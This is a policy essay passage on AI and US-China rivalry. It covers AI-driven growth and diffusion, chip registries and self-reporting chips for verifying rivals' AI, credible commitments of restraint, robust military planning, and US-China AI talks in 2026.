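AI would have to take over a great deal of work to make this possible. If it did half of all the work in an economy at negligible cost, and everyone it replaced moved to the other half, output would double. For output to be 2.13 times what it would otherwise have been, AI would have to take over about 53 per cent of all work within ten years. That would be hard without very good robots, because so much work is physical. Replacing workers who then stayed unemployed would add nothing to output.

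RAND's *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential* compares an economy with AI agents to one with only narrow AI tools. In its simulations, agents raise annual growth by a mean of 3.8 percentage points and a median of 2.6. If the economy with tools grew by 2 per cent a year, a steady lead of 3.8 points would make the economy with agents twice as large after about 19 years. RAND's own estimate for 2045 is higher, at 3.6 times as large, and a few simulations produce economies several orders of magnitude larger. These results assume that the economy adopts agents without major transition costs or policy limits, and RAND says its scenarios are not predictions.

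The rival would also have to go without the same AI for a long time. If it started growing at 10 per cent later, the leader would stay ahead, but its relative lead would stop widening:

| Delay before the rival also grows at 10% | Leader's eventual lead in output |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 4% |
| 1 year | 8% |
| 3 years | 25% |
| 5 years | 46% |
| 10 years | 113% |

Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months before 2026, according to Epoch AI. On these assumptions, a gap that short would barely affect the balance of economic power. A country would more than double its relative output only if its rival took most of a decade to catch up.

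### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A short lead would matter more if growth kept accelerating. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers an economy in which AI and robots do all the work, so that extra output can pay for extra workers, who produce still more output. In its simplest model, an economy that starts at size Y₀ has size

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

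after t years, where k sets how strongly growth feeds on itself. A larger economy grows faster. For example, let k be 0.03, and compare an economy of size 1 with one of size 0.5. The larger one is 3.5 times as big after 20 years and 11 times as big after 30. The formula gives an infinite economy a few years later, so it can only describe a limited period. Forethought also notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

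Trade weakens this argument. If the United States produces a quarter of the world's output and all other countries trade freely with one another, those countries form an economy three times as large, which would grow faster. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share by leading in AI, and that the United States and its allies together already have it.

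Forethought finds the spread of technology a stronger objection. Workers in a German factory could use advice from an American AI model to build better robots, but the factory and the robots would be in Germany. If several American companies competed to sell this advice, the German owners might keep most of the profit. The US government could ban such sales, but American companies would lose revenue and their customers might switch to Chinese companies. Competition between firms therefore tends to reduce the national lead that their AI creates.

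Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely way to do this is for the United States and its allies to extend their existing limits on AI chip exports. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) makes a similar distinction between temporary gains from being first and advantages that reinforce themselves.

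### Invention or diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, matters more to national power than inventing it. In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the leading chemical industry and many of the best scientists, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this largely to America's success at spreading machine tools and mass production across many industries. The country had many ordinary engineers who could adapt these technologies. Japan led in important parts of electronics in the 1980s, but computing spread more widely through the American economy.

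Faster adoption could matter much more than building AGI first. Suppose, with the same growth rates, that country A builds AGI eight months before country B, but A's firms take ten years to put it to use and B's take five. B's growth rises to 10 per cent four years and four months before A's does, and B's economy ends up 39 per cent larger relative to A's than it was before.

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, by Jacob Stokes, reaches a conclusion compatible with Ding's, although AGI would be more powerful than any technology in Ding's history. Stokes puts economic growth first among five ways AGI could shift power between the United States and China, but argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance.

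In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan explain why diffusion might stay slow even if AI keeps improving quickly. They call AI transformative, but expect the speed of its effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. A hospital with an excellent diagnostic model still has to change its staff's duties, settle who is liable for mistakes and persuade doctors to use the model. Only a quarter of American businesses use AI, years after good models became available, which is evidence for their view.

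But the past may be a poor guide if AI can do some of the adapting itself. An AI agent can already write the software that connects it to a company's records, whereas electric motors couldn't redesign the factories that used them. New firms could also organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from older ones. Ding's argument would weaken if AI replaced the skilled people that adoption still depends on.

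China is trying both to invent the best AI and to spread its use, though people often describe the United States as pursuing the first goal and China the second. In August 2025, China's State Council published a directive on AI Plus, which Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* calls the country's most comprehensive blueprint so far for developing and using AI. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that Beijing treats frontier research and the spread of AI as reinforcing each other.

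The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open-weight models let Chinese factories, logistics networks and robot makers use AI at low cost, which generates data from real work. China can collect such data from an unusually large manufacturing sector. But American factories can download the same models, and CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* expresses doubt that China's emphasis on diffusion has given it a clear advantage.

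A government that fears falling behind economically therefore has less reason to rush than a general who fears losing a war. Another country's growth doesn't by itself make anyone poorer, and adopting its technology a year late would leave a country only 8 per cent behind in the example above. Rapid growth is also hard to hide. An economy that grew by 10 per cent a year would use more electricity, build more and trade more. Outsiders could see much of this even if they disagreed about its total output, as they did about the Soviet Union's.

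## What can be done when estimates of a rival are unreliable?

Outsiders can't watch a rival's planning software improve the way they can watch its economy grow. A government that distrusts its estimates could try to make the rival's AI easier to see, reassure the rival about its own intentions, or choose plans that work even if the estimates are wrong.

| Response | How it works | What it needs | Main weakness |
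|---|---|---|---|
| Make AI easier to see | Track chips, test models and report accidents | Access to factories, data centres and laboratories | Inspectors may learn secrets and still miss a hidden model |
| Reassure the rival | Make a promise that would be painful to break | A penalty larger than the gain from breaking the promise | A country with a decisive lead may not care about the penalty |
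| Plan for uncertainty | Prepare for several possible levels of rival strength | Spare capacity and time for tests | Lower performance if the original estimate was right |

### Tracking chips and electricity

Leading AI models need large numbers of specialised chips, and no country makes the most advanced ones alone. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes an international registry of chip factories, AI chips and data centres. Inspectors could then compare the number of chips shipped from the factories with the number in registered data centres. If the factories had shipped a million and the data centres held 950,000, the missing 50,000 might be broken, smuggled or running in secret.

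A site's electricity use gives a rough estimate of how many chips it holds. If each chip and its cooling used 1.5 kilowatts, a site that drew 150 megawatts would hold about 100,000 chips. But it would draw about the same power whether the chips were used to answer customers' questions or plan air strikes. Aarne and Petrie point out that even under a cap on training runs, a country with more chips could use them to improve its algorithms faster.

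### Chips that report on themselves

Aarne and Petrie's main proposal is to put a small security processor next to each AI chip, in a case that disables the device if anyone tampers with it. The processor could confirm, for example, that a training run had stayed below an agreed size, without revealing the model. In a stricter version, the chip would not train a larger model until the model had passed safety checks.

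If an agreement relied on reports, a country could leave it at any time. Leaving would take longer if the chips themselves enforced the rules and accepted new rules only with the other members' cryptographic signatures. A country with its own chip factories could still leave gradually by making chips without the processor that enforces the rules.

Rivals would also have to trust the processor's design. Some people suspect the NSA of deliberately weakening two American encryption standards, so China might expect a hidden flaw in anything American. One answer is to give each device two processors, one made by each side, and have the device lock if their outputs differ.

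Inspectors would take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they examined one in 1,000, and a cheat had tampered with n devices, they would find at least one tampered device with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is 63 per cent for 1,000 tampered devices and more than 99 per cent for 5,000, but only 0.1 per cent for one. One device may be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system, so sampling is much better at exposing a large secret training programme than a single theft.

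### Why software is harder to inspect than missiles

Even a perfectly secure chip could not easily detect whether it was flying a drone, let alone whether the drone carried packages or bombs. In an essay for Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that this puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look almost the same, so a country can easily disguise one as the other. AI is also part of so many other systems that an inspection thorough enough to distinguish military from civilian AI would expose unrelated secrets.

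Nuclear technology is easier to inspect than AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, can visit a power station without learning much about the country's tanks or aircraft. Inspectors of an AI model might need its algorithms, its training data and details of how the armed forces use it. A rival that learned this could copy the model or look for ways to fool it.

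Vaynman and Volpe want governments to make military AI look different from civilian AI, and use rockets to show that this is possible. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s both countries kept missiles in hardened underground silos, where an attack was less likely to destroy them, while space rockets stayed above ground. They did this for military and engineering reasons, but it also let outsiders tell missiles from space rockets.

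A "cartel" of leading states and companies would deliberately separate military AI from other AI. Its members might run military AI on special chips and separate networks, mark it with a cryptographic watermark and accept regular audits. Other countries would have to follow the same rules to get military AI from a member. Companies might join for commercial reasons, as the American chemical industry did with the Chemical Weapons Convention, because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year.

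The watermark would identify the military systems of states that comply, but a state could cheat by leaving it off. An army could also download a civilian open-weight model and use it unmarked. Catching either would require audits of supposedly civilian systems, which would again risk exposing secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe accept that the cartel could work only if the advantage from cheating were brief and limited. They expect the major powers to reach AI milestones at about the same time, and commercial breakthroughs to become public. Breakthroughs seem less likely to become public now that American companies keep their strongest models internal. A country that could gain a decisive lead in secret would have a strong reason to cheat, so the cartel would be least reliable in the situation governments fear most.

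### When openness backfires

Outside evaluators could test a rival's models and publish only the results. METR has done something similar at Anthropic, although Anthropic redacted much of the evidence because it might help competitors. Rival governments would worry even more about revealing useful information, and evaluators could test only the models they knew about.

In his essay for the same collection, Karl Mueller warns that openness about AI development may make a rival less suspicious but also more capable. In some models of technology races, better information about a rival can also lead countries to take bigger risks. And openness could give a country a reason to attack if it revealed that the country was falling far behind.

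These are good reasons to be selective about what to reveal. Two countries could disclose how many chips they have without explaining how they train their models. They could also use an incident channel, a direct line for reporting AI accidents, to warn each other of a malfunction before anyone mistook it for an attack. Neither country would have to reveal how good its best model was. Mueller also favours better ways of tracing cyberattacks to their source, which a country can develop without revealing anything about its AI.

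### Could a rival believe a promise of restraint?

Openness can't reassure a rival if the truth is alarming. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower them all. They think such a lead may be impossible, but a rival that feared one might still start a war to prevent it.

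In their model, the rival must decide whether to attack without knowing if the American government is restrained or aggressive. A promise would restrain an aggressive government only if breaking it brought a penalty at least as large as the gain. Suppose that government values domination at 100, and the damage to its reputation from breaking a promise is 10. It would make the promise, wait until it had the advantage and then break it. American voters might not mind a broken promise to an enemy, and other countries might be too weak to punish the United States.

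A government can't reliably reassure a rival by spending money to look peaceful. A restrained government would pay 10 to avoid a war, but so would an aggressive one that expected to gain 100 later, so the rival can't tell from the payment which kind it faces. Even a sincere government may lose the next election, or become more ambitious once it has overwhelming power.

Patell and Guest suggest some stronger commitments, which they describe as speculative:

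- **Escrow.** The United States keeps many of its AI chips in another country and uses them remotely. If it breaks its promise, the host can seize or destroy them.
- **Active shields.** The United States builds weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks.
- **Automatic degradation.** A mechanism cuts the power to important military data centres if it detects an American first strike.

Deciding how many chips to put in escrow would be hard, because a deposit that looks enormous today might look small to a country whose economy AI had transformed. The United States might also take the chips back by force, though it would have to do so at the same moment it attacked its rival.

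Both sides would have reason to fool an active shield. Its owner could fake an attack on itself to unlock the weapons, and an enemy could hide a real attack to keep them locked. A missile that shuts down when it enters a rival's airspace would be harder to fool, because it only has to detect its own location. But the rival would still have to believe that the United States had no unrestricted missiles elsewhere.

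More conventional steps include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave, and giving Congress more say before a first strike. The wording of such a law would matter a great deal, since an AI-run attack might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. A 2014 bill, which never passed, would not have covered such an attack, because it applied to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week.

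These measures can prevent an attack even if they only partly convince the rival. Suppose again that a rival would attack if it put the chance of domination above 20 per cent. It thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a decisive lead is possible, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would get one, and an 80 per cent chance that the United States would then use it. Multiplying these gives a 24 per cent chance of domination, so the rival attacks. If reassurance lowers the last figure from 80 to 60 per cent, the chance of domination falls to 18 per cent and the rival waits.

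Patell and Guest conclude that American restraint could work if rivals are uncertain about American capabilities and intentions, but would be very hard to prove to a rival that was sure of an American lead. This seems right, and it means uncertainty about AI can sometimes help keep the peace. A promise of restraint needs to last only until the rival catches up.

Aarne and Petrie think a country that is behind may want more than a promise of restraint. It may prefer a guarantee that the leader won't get too far ahead, such as shared access to the best models or a veto over large new training runs. It has the most leverage to demand this early, before the gap grows. The leader would much rather promise restraint and keep its lead.

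### Plans that survive a wrong estimate

Governments can also prepare for surprises without a rival's cooperation. Frelinger and Mueller call their version the AGI Rideout strategy. Under it, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient, develop ways to counter fast-changing AI-enabled forces and keep its long-term options open. The strategy is not meant to win the race to AGI or slow it down. It borrows from the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

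Resilience might mean spreading computing power over more sites, with spare power supplies and backup copies of important models. Mueller notes that most such measures threaten nobody, but that private companies may resist the expense if they don't believe an attack is likely. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that even a modest advantage in resilience could compound into a decisive one, which would give companies a better reason to pay.

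Mazarr proposes a combination of resilience, restraint and assurance as an alternative to the threats of sabotage in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Resilience can conflict with assurance. A well-protected AI industry is a less tempting target, but a rival that counted on being able to sabotage it may feel less safe.

Armed forces can apply the same thinking to a single plan. Suppose a government has to defend an island and isn't sure how good its rival's AI is. The figures below, invented for illustration, are the chances of a successful defence:

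| Plan | Rival well behind | Rival slightly behind | Rival ahead | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fast, AI-run command network | 80% | 90% | 20% | 63% |
| Scattered units that can fight without the network | 75% | 75% | 65% | 72% |
| Heavy fortifications | 50% | 55% | 70% | 58% |

If analysts think the rival is slightly behind, the command network looks best, but the defence will probably fail if the rival is actually ahead and can hack it. The scattered units are not the best choice under any single estimate, but they have the highest average and are never more than 15 points below the best plan. The network is the better choice only if the government is more than 57 per cent sure that the rival is slightly behind, assuming the remaining probability is split evenly among the other estimates.

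This method fails if all the estimates are wrong in the same direction. During the missile gap, a planner could have tested every plan against the low, middle and high figures in the official forecast for mid-1961 and still have prepared for a Soviet force at least 35 times too large. The range of cases should therefore be wider than the analysts' range of estimates. But it needs a limit, because an armed service that wants a larger budget can always imagine a more threatening rival.

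Staged adoption limits the damage from a government's errors about its own AI. An army might use a new model first in exercises, then to plan supplies, and only later to choose targets. In the earlier example, adopting an unreliable AI system without testing it cut a country's chance of winning a war from 60 to 58 per cent. If tests caught every faulty system and the country kept its old equipment in those cases, its chance would be 68 per cent.

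While a country tests a new system, it has to rely on its old equipment. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than 1 per cent of the time, testers need about 300 trials in a row without a failure. Meeting the Pentagon's 30-day rule for adopting new models would therefore require about ten trials a day. Testers might have to start again if the model is updated. Peacetime trials also can only imitate an enemy.

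### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the delegations were badly matched, because the United States sent technical experts while China's team included political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the Geneva channel did not continue after the American administration changed.

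The U.S. and China resumed talks on AI under President Trump shortly before Xi's visit in September 2026, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. At the summit, the two governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report.

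The U.S. and Chinese accounts of the September agreement differ on what to call AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese statement, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI". The name itself matters little, but in an emergency the two governments would need to agree on what counts as an AI incident.

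Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). An officer who approved a machine's plan after two seconds would satisfy the rule as Bessent described it, and outsiders could not tell how long the officer had considered it.

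Broader limits look unlikely for now. At Shenzhen, Xi called for cooperation on AI safety while Trump rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Three days earlier, the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Brookings lists how the dialogue relates to these controls among the issues the governments still have to settle. That could be difficult, since China might suspect that an international chip registry was a way to enforce the controls. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

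More than 1,300 AI workers have called for slower development. Whether one country can safely slow down alone depends on how far ahead it is. A country with a seven-month lead could pause for three months and still be four months ahead, even if its rival kept going. If its real lead were two months, it would end up a month behind. A joint slowdown would avoid this problem, but each government would need evidence that the other had slowed down too. Aarne and Petrie's chips could check whether training runs stayed under a size cap, but not whether a laboratory had found a better algorithm.
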